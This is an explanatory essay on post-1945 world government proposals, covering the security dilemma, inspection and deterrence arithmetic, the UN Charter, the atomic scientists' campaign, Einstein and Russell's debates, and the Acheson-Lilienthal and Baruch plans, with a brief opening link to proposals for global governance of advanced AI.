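# World government proposals after 1945 and the singleton and global surveillance ideas applied to advanced AI

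## World government and the security problem it was meant to solve

World government means a political authority above all states that can make law for them and enforce it. None has existed, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces proposals for one back to antiquity. The idea came closest to becoming a mass political cause after August 1945, when the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded many scientists and a large popular movement that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom recast the idea as the "singleton", a world order with one top decision-maker, and in 2019 he argued that humanity might survive some future technologies only under strong global governance and near-total surveillance. More recent proposals would place advanced AI under a single international authority, largely because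 of worries about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Some would control compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models.

Behind the proposals of 1945 lay an argument about why states that would rather live in peace arm against each other anyway.

### Sovereignty, anarchy and the security dilemma

Sovereignty is supreme authority within a territory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines authority as a recognised right to command, which is more than the power to coerce, and "supreme" as meaning that nobody within the territory holds a higher right. Other states also may not interfere in how a sovereign governs. In international relations, a world of such states is called an anarchy because no authority exists above them. This does not imply disorder, since states under anarchy trade, sign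 treaties and often keep them.

Supreme authority can be limited to certain subjects. Members of the European Union govern their own defence but run trade policy jointly with the Union's institutions. A state could in principle surrender to a world body its right to keep certain weapons and remain sovereign over its schools.

Anarchy becomes dangerous through the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) defined this as a situation in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make others less safe. Bars on a window protect a house without threatening the neighbours, but a fleet large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes could also raid a rival's coast or cut off its colonies. When Germany built up its own navy before the First World War, the British saw a threat and often overlooked that German trade and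 colonies were already vulnerable to the British fleet. Reassurance helps only to a degree, because even a government that sincerely wants to leave things as they are cannot bind its successors.

The security dilemma is more severe for states that would lose more if others caught them unarmed. In Jervis's example, Britain after the Napoleonic Wars could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions before responding. Austria could not wait because it was surrounded by strong powers, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Thomas Hobbes had argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that states are less vulnerable than individuals, and used this as a reason to stop short of a world sovereign. Individuals without a government live in misery, he argued, but anarchy among states does not bring the same misery because states protect the industry of their subjects. He also thought leagues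 between states can do some good while they last.

The atomic bomb weakened Hobbes's premise. Jervis argues that the easier it is to destroy a state, the more reason that state has either to join a larger and safer unit or to arm heavily and strike at slight provocation. Advocates of world government chose the first option. A complication less apparent in 1945 is that when neither side can protect itself from the other's retaliation, neither has much to gain from attacking. Jervis counts this kind of mutual deterrence among the conditions that ease the security dilemma.

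Fear does not explain every war, so a plan to prevent war also has to deal with ambitious states. In the 1930s, British governments took Hitler for an insecure leader with limited grievances and tried to reassure him, with disastrous results.

### An arms race in numbers

A British army memorandum of March 1903, which Jervis reprints in a footnote, illustrates the logic of an arms race. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. He reasoned that if only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He favoured building, and did not list the possibility that neither side would build.

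The same structure is easier to see with invented numbers. Two states, A and B, each choose whether to arm or disarm. A's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **A arms** | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B disarms, A gets 30 by disarming and 40 by arming. If B arms, A gets 0 by disarming and 10 by arming. A gets 10 more by arming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both arm and get 10 each, although each would get 30 if both disarmed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

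Suppose instead that arming against a disarmed neighbour brings only 20, because neither state wants to exploit the other. A would then rather disarm if B does, and would arm only out of fear that B will arm. If A puts the chance that B will disarm at *q*, disarming is worth 30*q* on average and arming is worth 20*q* + 10(1 − *q*), so disarming is better when *q* is above one half. This version is called the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together unless one of them runs off after a rabbit. Good information about the other side can solve a Stag Hunt, but not a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a state that knows its rival has disarmed still does better by arming.

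### Adding an enforcer

Suppose A and B, back in the first table, sign a disarmament agreement, and an outside body undertakes to inspect both and punish violations. A state that arms in secret and escapes detection gains 10. One that the inspectors catch ends up 40 worse off than if it had kept the agreement. With *p* as the chance of detection, the average return from cheating is

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*

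which falls to zero at *p* = 1/5. At a 10 percent chance of detection cheating still earns 5 on average, and at 30 percent it loses 5. Because arming adds 10 in both columns of the table, the result is the same whether or not the other state is cheating. Above one in five, keeping the agreement is each side's best choice regardless of what it believes about the other.

If cheating brings a gain of *G* when undetected and a loss of *L* when detected, it is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection, *p*, exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). Inspectors can therefore miss many violations and still deter cheating when the gain is small and the loss large. If *L* is 40 and the gain rises from 10 to 160, as with a weapon that would let its owner dictate to everyone else, the required probability of detection rises from 20 percent to 80 percent. If detection brings no loss, no rate of detection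 is high enough to deter cheating.

The longer a secret programme takes, the more chances inspectors have to find it. If it takes three years and each annual inspection has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the overall chance of discovery is about 27 percent, enough to deter in the original example. Jervis makes the related point that breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones lets each side check the other's conduct at every step and lose little if the other defects. He adds that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a state will not later develop aggressive intentions and the weapons to act on them, though it can relieve present fears and give warning.

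The arithmetic shows that detection and a penalty are needed, but not that a government has to supply them. The inspectors could work for a technical agency, or each side could watch the other with its own intelligence services. The victim can also impose the penalty. Suppose A and B face the same table every year. A cheats and gains 10 in the first year, then B finds out and rearms, and from then on A receives 10 a year instead of 30. Over two years that reduction adds up to 40, the same as the imagined enforcer's penalty. This reasoning assumes that B can still rearm after the first year. If a surprise attack settles the contest at once, A faces no later losses. The case for a standing authority that can act before the attack is most persuasive in that situation.

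In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, a later essay on the Cold War, Jervis accepted that the possibility of war cannot be eliminated without a world government. But he argued that hostile states nearly always share important military interests, above all in avoiding a war neither wants, and that arms control can build on these interests without an authority above the states. The two claims are compatible because making war unlikely is easier than making it impossible. His account gives mixed support for relying on agreements alone. The great advances in arms control came when the Soviet Union was liberalising under Gorbachev, and Jervis credits them more to that internal change than to technical ingenuity. A later government may undo progress that depended on its predecessor's reforms.

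### Five arrangements that are often confused

Inspection and punishment can come from very different institutions, and writers on all sides have used "world government" loosely for most of them.

| Arrangement | Who makes the rules | Whom the rules bind | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The signatories, by consent | The signatory states | The signatories themselves |
| International control of one technology | An international body, within that field only | States, and often the facilities that handle the technology | The body owns, licenses or inspects; punishment may stay with states |
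| Confederation, such as the United Nations | Delegates of member governments, often subject to vetoes | Member states | The members, with their own forces |
| World federation | Common institutions, over a short list of subjects | States and individuals | Federal courts and federal forces |
| Domination by one state | The dominant state | Everyone else | The dominant state's forces |

International control can be intrusive even when it is limited to one industry. An agency that owned every mine and plant in an industry would have more power over that industry than a confederation has in any area, but it would have no authority over borders or taxes.

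The distinction between confederation and federation causes the most confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes a typical confederation as one that members may leave, and whose centre has only the authority they delegate to it, has no tax base or electorate of its own, and makes decisions that bind governments but do not apply directly to citizens. A federation divides power between two levels under a constitution that neither can change alone, and both levels act directly on citizens. Immanuel Kant proposed a "pacific federation" of free states as an alternative to a world monarchy, which he thought would end in despotism. Despite its name, his proposal is a confederation in this sense.

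A world federation need not have broad powers. In 1946 Albert Einstein, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called for a government that would have sole control of offensive weapons and settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision, under a constitution the nations had approved. A single state could also end wars between states by dominating the others, but it would do so by conquest or intimidation, and the other peoples would have no share in making the rules.

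The classic argument that a confederation cannot enforce its laws without war comes from the debate over how to govern the thirteen American states. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for men and money but had no power to raise either from individual citizens. In *Federalist No. 15*, published in December 1787, Alexander Hamilton argued that Congress's resolutions were therefore laws in theory but recommendations in practice. He reasoned that a law needs a penalty for disobedience, imposed either by courts and officers or by military force. Courts can punish individuals, but only an army can enforce a sentence against a state, so in a union that governs only states, every breach of the law leads to war or goes unpunished. He added that disobedience spreads, because states that contribute their share see others contributing less and become unwilling to bear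 more. Hamilton proposed extending the union's authority to individual citizens.

On Hamilton's argument, a federation could arrest the official who ordered a secret weapons plant, while a confederation would have to bomb or blockade the country that housed it. The difference is real, but Hamilton's choice between courts and armies is too stark, because governments can also punish each other by cutting trade or withholding future cooperation. The European Union's members have followed common trade rules for decades with no union army to coerce them. That precedent is weaker evidence for weapons, since the same governments have kept their sovereignty over defence. A government's soldiers will also protect an official who secretly builds a bomb on its orders from any federal marshal. Unless the federation has the stronger force, trying to arrest him could start the war the arrest was meant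 to avoid.

### What the 1945 Charter left out

Delegates signed the United Nations Charter in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. The Charter is based on the sovereign equality of member states and created a loose confederation. The UN is somewhat tighter than a model confederation in one respect, because the Charter has articles on suspending and expelling members but none on leaving.

The United Nations closely fits what Hamilton called "legislation for states", since it received no general power over individuals. Only states can join, and the members pay its expenses. Its principal court, the International Court of Justice, decides disputes between states. If the losing party ignores a judgment, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which may act if it sees fit. For armed force, the Council depends on troops that members promise under special agreements, which each member must ratify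 at home.

Majority votes in the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote, seldom bind members. The Assembly can only make recommendations on peace, security and disarmament, though it does apportion the organisation's expenses among members. The Security Council can order economic sanctions or military action, and members agree to carry out its decisions. On regulating armaments, however, even the Council's task is to draw up plans and submit them to members.

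The third omission matters most for enforcement. Under the 1945 United Nations Charter, a substantive decision of the Council needed seven votes out of eleven, including those of all five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Since 1965 it has needed nine out of fifteen, still including all five. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes recommending a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. In the earlier formula, the penalty that the Council can impose on a permanent member without its consent is therefore zero, however good the inspections are.

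Hamilton's own reasoning can be used to defend the veto. Military enforcement against the United States or the Soviet Union would have meant a world war, so a Council free to order it might have caused the catastrophe it existed to prevent. Advocates of world government could answer that the danger lay in leaving the great powers with armies large enough to fight such a war. But under the Charter they could not outvote the great powers to change this. An amendment takes effect only when two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members, have ratified it, so any one of the five can also block a proposal to abolish the veto.

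## 1945 to 1948: atomic scientists argue for a world government

The United Nations Charter was six weeks old when an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb concluded that an organisation whose strongest members kept their armies and vetoes could not control the weapon. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, a site of the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme that built the bomb, became a centre of the campaign for a stronger organisation. A history of that campaign in Inkstick quotes a statement of 13 November 1945 in which Oak Ridge scientists demanded international control "with teeth in it" and above the sovereignty of nations. Four of them had already decided that no confederation could keep the peace, and that every nation would have to give up its power to declare war and keep an army. After the statement, the four wrote to 154 leaders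 in science, culture and politics, mostly American and British, asking whether to found a world government at once or let the United Nations grow into one, and more than 100 answered.

The wider movement's slogan, according to Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, was "No secret; no defense; world control!" Spelled out, the argument for world government ran roughly as follows:

1. No country can keep the bomb secret, so several will soon have it.
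2. No defence against it exists or is in sight.
3. Rivalry among armed sovereign states sooner or later ends in war.
4. Therefore states must hand their power to make war to an authority above them.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which the slogan leaves out. If armed rivals can coexist indefinitely, the spread of a weapon against which there is no defence is alarming but does not require any country to give up its sovereignty.

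### How the premises held up

The claim that the bomb could not be kept secret had the best support. Thorfin Hogness, who had directed the chemistry division of the project's Chicago laboratory, argued in the University of Chicago Magazine in autumn 1945 that the greatest secret had been that the bomb worked, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. The Smyth report, an official American account released ten days after Hiroshima, outlined the route other countries could follow. They mainly lacked industrial plant and technical experience. Hogness thought that withholding basic science would push them into large research programmes of their own, which might overtake the American one. Niebuhr (1945), a theologian who later became a prominent critic of world government, agreed in *The Atomic Issue* that nobody could keep the secret locked away.

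The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949 and Britain on 3 October 1952. Neither case reliably shows how quickly a country could build a bomb from published science alone, because Soviet spies had worked inside the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it as partners. But the premise requires only that the American monopoly be short, and it lasted four years.

Hogness compared the bomb with earlier weapons that had prompted defences, such as armour against the lance and jamming against radar. In those cases the attacker's advantage at any one time had been small. He put the new bomb at 40 million pounds of TNT and guessed that the next war might bring bombs of a billion pounds. His guess was too low, as the American test at Bikini in March 1954 released the equivalent of about 15 million tons, or 30 billion pounds. In a memorandum of March 1945, which the CERN Courier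 quotes, the physicist Leo Szilard had also pointed out that stopping aircraft would not be enough, because an enemy with such bombs would not need to attack American cities from the air.

Albert Einstein stated the third premise most flatly, saying that war is inevitable as long as sovereign nations possess great power. In 1945, after two world wars in a little over thirty years, that was easy to believe. The United States and the Soviet Union then spent four decades in an arms race without going to war with each other. Einstein gave no date, so this does not refute him. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, and independent from one year to the next, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be about 45 percent. A risk of 10 percent a year is much harder to reconcile with the record, since the chance of avoiding nuclear war for even forty years would be about 1.5 percent.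 The history is therefore compatible with a persistent danger, but it counts against the view that an arms race would bring war within a few years.

Part of the explanation is mutual deterrence, which depends on the lack of a defence, so the second premise counts against the third. Most of the scientists underrated deterrence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*, Ivan Oelrich (2007) observes that they expected several wary powers in shifting alliances, as before 1914, and did not foresee two blocs whose arsenals would largely hold each other in check. He concludes that dealing with nuclear dangers does not require a world government. He seems right about the Cold War, but deterrence reduced the danger without removing it, and anyone who thinks the 1 percent figure is realistic has reason to keep looking for something better.

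### Reves, Einstein and the fear of tyranny

The movement's main text, *The Anatomy of Peace*, came out in June 1945, before the public knew of the bomb. Its author, the Hungarian-born publisher and literary agent Emery Reves, argued that whatever combatants think they are fighting about, all wars happen because groups live in contact with each other under no common law. Tribes, feudal lords and city states had all fought in that condition, and stopped when a larger unit took over their sovereignty. In his view, nation states were now in the same position and needed the same remedy. He thought treaties and leagues could not help because they left sovereignty where it was, and he dismissed the United Nations for the same reason. In October 1945 Einstein, the novelist Thomas Mann, Senator J. William Fulbright and the former Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts signed an open letter that called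 for a federal constitution of the world and told Americans to read Reves.

Civil wars are the obvious problem for Reves's theory. The American Civil War, the bloodiest in the country's history, broke out inside a federation that already had a common government and courts. Reves could reply that the southern states had reclaimed their sovereignty by seceding. But then his law means little more than that people who accept a common authority do not go to war over it, and it doesn't explain how to get them to accept one.

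Einstein commended Reves again in an interview with the broadcaster Raymond Swing, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in November 1945. Time's *Einstein on Politics* described the interview as ghost-written by Swing. Einstein wanted the United States to announce at once that it would give the secret of the bomb to a world government, not to the United Nations or the Soviet Union. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would found this government and commit their entire military strength to it. Because the Soviet Union did not have the bomb, he wanted its government to write the first draft of the constitution, to ease its distrust. One American, one Briton and one Russian would then negotiate the text, since he thought a committee of six or seven would probably fail. Smaller countries could join or stay out.

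This government would have power over all military matters. It could also intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority and created the kind of instability that leads to war. Einstein gave Spain and Argentina as examples. He granted that a minority ruled the Soviet Union too, but did not consider that a threat to peace. It is hard to find a reason for treating Spain and the Soviet Union differently, except that the plan needed Stalin's consent.

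Asked by himself whether he feared the tyranny of a world government, Einstein answered "Of course I do," but he feared another war still more. He thought any government was bound to be evil to some extent, and that a world government was preferable to the far greater evil of war. This argument depends heavily on the third premise. Even a bad world government may be the better choice if war is certain without one, but if war is only possible, a reader has to weigh the chance of war against the chance of tyranny, and Einstein estimated neither. He said that atomic war might kill two thirds of mankind and that civilisation would recover, but he did not discuss how anyone would recover from a tyranny that held all the weapons.

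Two years later, in *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) complained that nothing since the first bomb had made the world safer from war. He now also accepted civil war as one of the risks of a world government, because he would not allow its members to secede (passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes*, 2008).

### Where the scientists disagreed

*Splitting the Atom and Uniting the World* (2025), a University of Chicago master's thesis, argues from archives and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the scientists' visions differed widely. Pacifist internationalists wanted to abolish war, while pragmatists wanted international control of atomic energy. These aims reflected different ideas of scientific freedom and of what scientists owed to society. The thesis finds that appeals to free, international science at first supported the case for world government, then destabilised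 it as the Cold War set in.

The scientists disagreed largely about timing. In a statement he drafted for the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin*, accepted the goal of world government but doubted that anyone could reach it before the arms race became dangerous. He therefore saw international controls as the urgent task. Wittner reports in *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* that the movement increasingly worked for such controls. Einstein had warned against this approach in the 1945 interview. He argued that if the United States moved one step at a time while keeping the bomb secret, countries without the secret would see no convincing reason for the delay and would grow more suspicious. Both warnings proved sound, since no world government was formed and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American scheme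 for international control.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory where the project designed the bomb, raised a deeper objection in a letter to Einstein that autumn. He argued that American history up to the Civil War showed how hard it was to establish a federal authority over societies with profoundly different values. The United States and the Soviet Union in 1945 differed at least as much as the free and slave states had. An advocate of world government could reply that the Civil War left the states under one army and that they have not fought each other since, but it took a war to settle the matter, and the next such war would involve atomic bombs.

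Common Dreams' *Oppenheimer and World Government* nevertheless counts Oppenheimer among the leading proponents of the idea. The two descriptions are compatible because he publicly agreed in 1946 that there could be no permanent peace without world government. But he worked toward an authority for atomic energy alone, which required much less of states that disagreed about how to live.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had approached the American and British governments during the war, before the bomb existed. He later called his goal an "open world", and set it out in full in a letter to the United Nations in 1950. States would remain sovereign but give up secrecy, so that people, ideas and scientific information could move freely across borders. If every government could see what every laboratory was doing, none would need to arm out of fear of a hidden programme. In Stag Hunt terms, Bohr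 proposed to supply the information that lets each side trust the other. He added that a government which refused would be admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause, but Stalin's government was willing to be seen that way. Bohr's appeal to fairness also tended to overlook that a closed society had more to lose from openness than the United States did.

Szilard proposed that a supranational body of scientists monitor the armaments of states that did not trust each other. He reasoned that a secret weapons programme needs scientists, and that some of them might put loyalty to mankind first. The Federation of American Scientists essay calls this naive given the later record of the Soviet Union, Iran and North Korea. A physicist in Moscow who reported a hidden plant would have risked his own life and probably his family's. Szilard did not expect inspection alone to be enough. In 1947 he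 wrote an open letter to Stalin and asked the American government for permission to send it, because an act of 1799 restricts private diplomacy. He wrote that both countries would have to rise above the situation to avoid another war.

### The book, the film and the committee

Most of these men wrote for *One World or None*, a paperback the Federation of American Scientists published in 1946. It cost a dollar and sold about 100,000 copies. The physicist Philip Morrison described what one small atomic bomb would do to New York, the radar expert Louis Ridenour explained why no defence would work, and the chemist Harold Urey predicted that the bomb would spread fear and secrecy among governments. Einstein called for a supranational organisation with its own army. Oelrich rates the technical chapters far above the political ones, although he thinks Urey was right.

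A film of the same name followed in October 1946, with Swing as narrator. In a little over nine minutes it contrasted the lance of a Roman soldier, which killed one enemy, with a bomb that had killed more than 100,000 people, and showed what such a bomb would do to an American city. Its recommendation, milder than its title, was that nations unite within the United Nations, abolish war and put atomic weapons under international control.

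In May 1946 Einstein became chairman of the new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised money for this kind of public education. Urey was vice-chairman, and the other trustees included Szilard, Hogness and the physicist Hans Bethe. The Committee published six statements and described them as facts that all scientists accepted. Some were technical, such as the statement that other nations could rediscover the secret processes by themselves. Others were political forecasts, on which physicists had no special authority. One was that if war broke out, the combatants would use atomic bombs and destroy civilisation. The Korean War began in 1950, and the combatants neither used atomic bombs nor destroyed civilisation. The sixth statement was that the only solution was international control of atomic energy and ultimately the elimination of war. It did not mention a world government,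 which the members came to demand as hopes for international control faded.

Einstein appealed for a million dollars in April 1947. By the end of 1948 the trustees had concluded that educating mankind about atomic energy would take a long time and that an emergency committee was unsuited to the task. They formally dissolved the committee in 1951. Einstein wanted to leave the remaining money to the Quakers, but it went to the *Bulletin*, which he thought had become a publication of neutral information.

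### What to do if the Soviet Union refused

In October 1947 Einstein wrote an open letter to the United Nations General Assembly. He wanted the Assembly to have authority over the Security Council, and voters to elect the Assembly's delegates directly. If the Soviet Union refused to join a world government, he argued, the other countries should form one without it and let it join later.

Four of the most senior scientists in the Soviet Union answered Einstein in the Moscow weekly *New Times*: Sergei Vavilov (the president of the Academy of Sciences), Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe and Nikolai Semyonov. The Emergency Committee printed their letter with Einstein's reply in *Doctor Einstien's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (Vavilov, Frumkin and colleagues, 1948). The four argued that a world state would be a signboard for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies, which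 had outgrown their own borders and wanted other people's markets. They said the Soviet Union had fought foreign armies to keep its independence and would not give it up. They thought direct elections would not help, because money would decide them in capitalist countries and foreign administrators would decide them in the colonies. They also argued that a world government without the Soviet Union would be a hostile bloc.

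It is impossible to say how far the four believed this. Vavilov's brother, the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, had died in one of Stalin's prisons in 1943, and no Soviet scientist could safely have agreed with Einstein in print. But one of their worries makes sense even without the ideology. Countries friendly to the United States held a large majority in the Assembly of 1947, so Einstein's reform would have removed the Soviet veto and left the Soviet Union in a permanent minority.

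In his reply of early 1948, Einstein agreed with part of their case for socialism and said he understood why Russians mistrusted the outside world. But he rejected the claims that capitalism was to blame for every evil and that a socialist economy would by itself end war. He noted that the four opposed anarchy in economic life yet defended it with equal passion in international politics, in the form of unlimited sovereignty. He argued that avoiding total destruction had to come before every other goal. This is a good answer to the claim that sovereignty is sacred, but it does not explain why a government that expects to lose every vote should join.

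The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the Soviet Union would have to be frightened into joining a world government. Nine days after the bombing of Nagasaki, he published an article in *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945) that called for an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, control of all uranium and enough armed force to guard both. He feared this was Utopian. He thought it would be less desirable, but still better than the destruction of civilised life, for the United States to use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on every country outside a close American alliance. If this took one or two wars, he thought they would be short, but he did not expect the United States to do it. Two weeks later, according to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wrote privately that preventive war was the only way to save the world and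 that he would never advocate it.

By 1947 Russell had set out his argument in ten propositions, which Blitz (2000) reprints in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*. He argued that only a single government with a monopoly of the worst weapons could prevent great wars, and that an authority over atomic energy was the first step towards it. The United States had proposed such an authority and Russia had resisted. Russell thought world government might come peacefully if diplomatic pressure by many nations overcame Russia's resistance. Otherwise, he thought war was inevitable sooner or later and would be less destructive if it came soon.

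The reasoning is easier to judge with symbols. Let a threat succeed with probability *s*, and otherwise lead to an early war at cost *E*. Without a threat, a later war comes with probability *r* and costs *D*. If peace costs nothing, threatening is the better policy when

(1 − *s*)*E* < *rD*

Suppose the early war does 10 units of harm, the later one does 100, and the threat has a 30 percent chance of success. Then threatening is better whenever *r* exceeds 7 percent. Russell treated *r* as close to 100 percent, so he had little doubt that threatening was better. But if the early war does 60 units of harm, *r* has to exceed 42 percent. The editors of Russell's papers note that in July 1945 the Soviet Union was overwhelmingly strong in Eastern Europe, Austria and East Germany, so it is doubtful that the war would have been short and done little harm. The long peace that followed suggests that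 his figure for *r* was also much too high.

Einstein read a version of this case in November 1947 and offered to reprint it through the Emergency Committee if Russell would change it. He objected to the claim that Moscow was stalling until it could win an atomic war, because he thought printing it would feed the talk of preventive war he already heard around him. He wanted less American leadership, and an appeal to Soviet self-interest instead of "pressure". He also denied that inspectors of atomic plants could become the core of a world government, while Russell valued them because they would learn how to run one. Russell refused the changes. He had favoured appeasing Germany before 1939 and did not want to repeat the mistake. He now thought "frightening Russia" was the only hope for peace, though a slender one.

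It is still disputed whether Russell went on to advocate preventive war. At Westminster School in November 1948 he said that if Russia persisted in its aggressive policy, the alternatives were war before it had the bomb, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. Nigel Lawson, who heard the speech as a pupil and later became British chancellor, remembered a call for a nuclear attack. Sibthorp (1970), who organised the meeting, wrote in *Philosophic doubt* that Lawson's memory was entirely correct and described the trouble of explaining the speech away to the press. At the time, Russell (1948) denied in *Lord Russell's Address* that he had urged immediate war, and said he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force and to make this clear to Russia.

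In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, Blitz defends Russell. The published text makes the three alternatives depend on Soviet policy staying as it was, and elsewhere in the talk Russell preferred a fourth outcome in which Western strength kept the peace. Blitz appears to be right about the wording, but the distinction matters less than he suggests. In another article that year, Russell wrote that he did not believe anyone could persuade the Russians they would lose, so he expected a war. He was recommending a threat that he expected to fail, which is close to recommending war. The Cambridge University Labour Club saw little difference. Its members voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn his remarks on preventive war, as Bone relates in *Two Letters Preventive War 1950–51*.

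Russell's later accounts vary. In 1951 he admitted that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan, and soon afterwards he told journalists there had been something to be said for trying to "bully" them into it. He continued to deny having supported preventive war until 1959, when he said in a television interview that he had been prepared to fight if the Russians had not given in, because nobody can make a threat without being ready to have the bluff called. By then he had changed his mind about the danger. He traced the change to Stalin's death in 1953 and the Bikini test of 1954, and he came to blame the United States more and more. In 1955 he and Einstein issued a joint statement with nine other scientists, including a member of the French Communist Party. They warned that abolishing war would mean distasteful limits on national sovereignty, but in their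 resolution they asked governments only to settle their disputes peacefully.

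## 1946 to 1948: the failed plan for international control of atomic energy

The Baruch Plan, which Russell hoped to frighten Stalin into accepting, was the most serious attempt any government has made to put a weapon technology under the control of a world body. It grew out of a meeting in Moscow in December 1945, where the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to propose a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly created the Commission in January 1946 and asked it for ways to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect states that complied from states that did not. Many atomic scientists hoped this would lead to a world government, but the three ministers had not agreed to that.

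The State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to draft a US policy. The committee passed the job to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. The others were Oppenheimer and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks, they set out what historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

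### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants started with the idea most people had, a treaty banning atomic bombs and a force of inspectors to check compliance, but unanimously abandoned it. Whether a country wants atomic power or a bomb, it mines uranium, refines it, and then either makes plutonium in a reactor or separates out a rare form of uranium called uranium-235. Inspectors would therefore have to work out what the owner of a lawful plant meant to do with its product.

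Inspection would have taken an enormous staff. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant separating uranium-235 by diffusion, one of the methods used at Oak Ridge. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, including the whereabouts of scientists and probably students, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. They doubted that able scientists would want the job, and thought it might attract the sort of men who had joined the Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the science, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

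Their main objection was political. As long as states ran rival atomic industries, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. This is the security dilemma again, and inspectors who constantly questioned a country's good faith might well make it worse.

### What the authority would own

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would carry out every dangerous activity itself. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: finding the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. The Authority would have a monopoly of

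- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium in its 235 form;
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

The list is short because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if clay or iron could be used instead.

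States and companies could do the rest, which included using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, under licence, building power reactors. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, treated to make it useless for bombs. The consultants thought that a state that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing of this kind is not possible, though people at the time believed it was.

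Ownership made the inspectors' task much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". A secret programme would also need its own refinery, production plant and bomb works, and they thought an effort on that scale impossible to hide. If inspectors had an independent 30 percent chance of finding each of these four installations, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. That is close to the 80 percent needed, in the earlier example, to deter a state from seeking a weapon that would let it dictate to everyone else.

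A government could also seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend the plants, and expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. They wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that if one state seized its share, the others would have similar facilities within their own borders. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the Commission, later estimated that this warning might come twelve months before the state's first bomb, or less if the state had prepared in secret.

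The ultimate penalty was therefore that the other powers would arm too, which required no world government. This threat would do little to protect a small country with no atomic plants of its own, unless a larger one chose to defend it. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the consultants had deliberately set enforcement aside and had also avoided the question of the veto.

They also left open when the United States would give up its bombs. Acheson's committee, whose members included General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, stressed in a covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The consultants argued that the order of the steps would affect whether other nations accepted the plan, but not whether it could work. This was technically correct, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union,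 so in practice the two questions were hard to separate.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he proposed keeping the Authority and its monopoly of dangerous activities but adding punishments for violations. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority, and wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

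Baruch also suggested that the United Nations hold individuals responsible, as the Allies were doing at Nuremberg. This was Hamilton's remedy of governing persons instead of states. However, the Allies could try German leaders because they had already conquered Germany.

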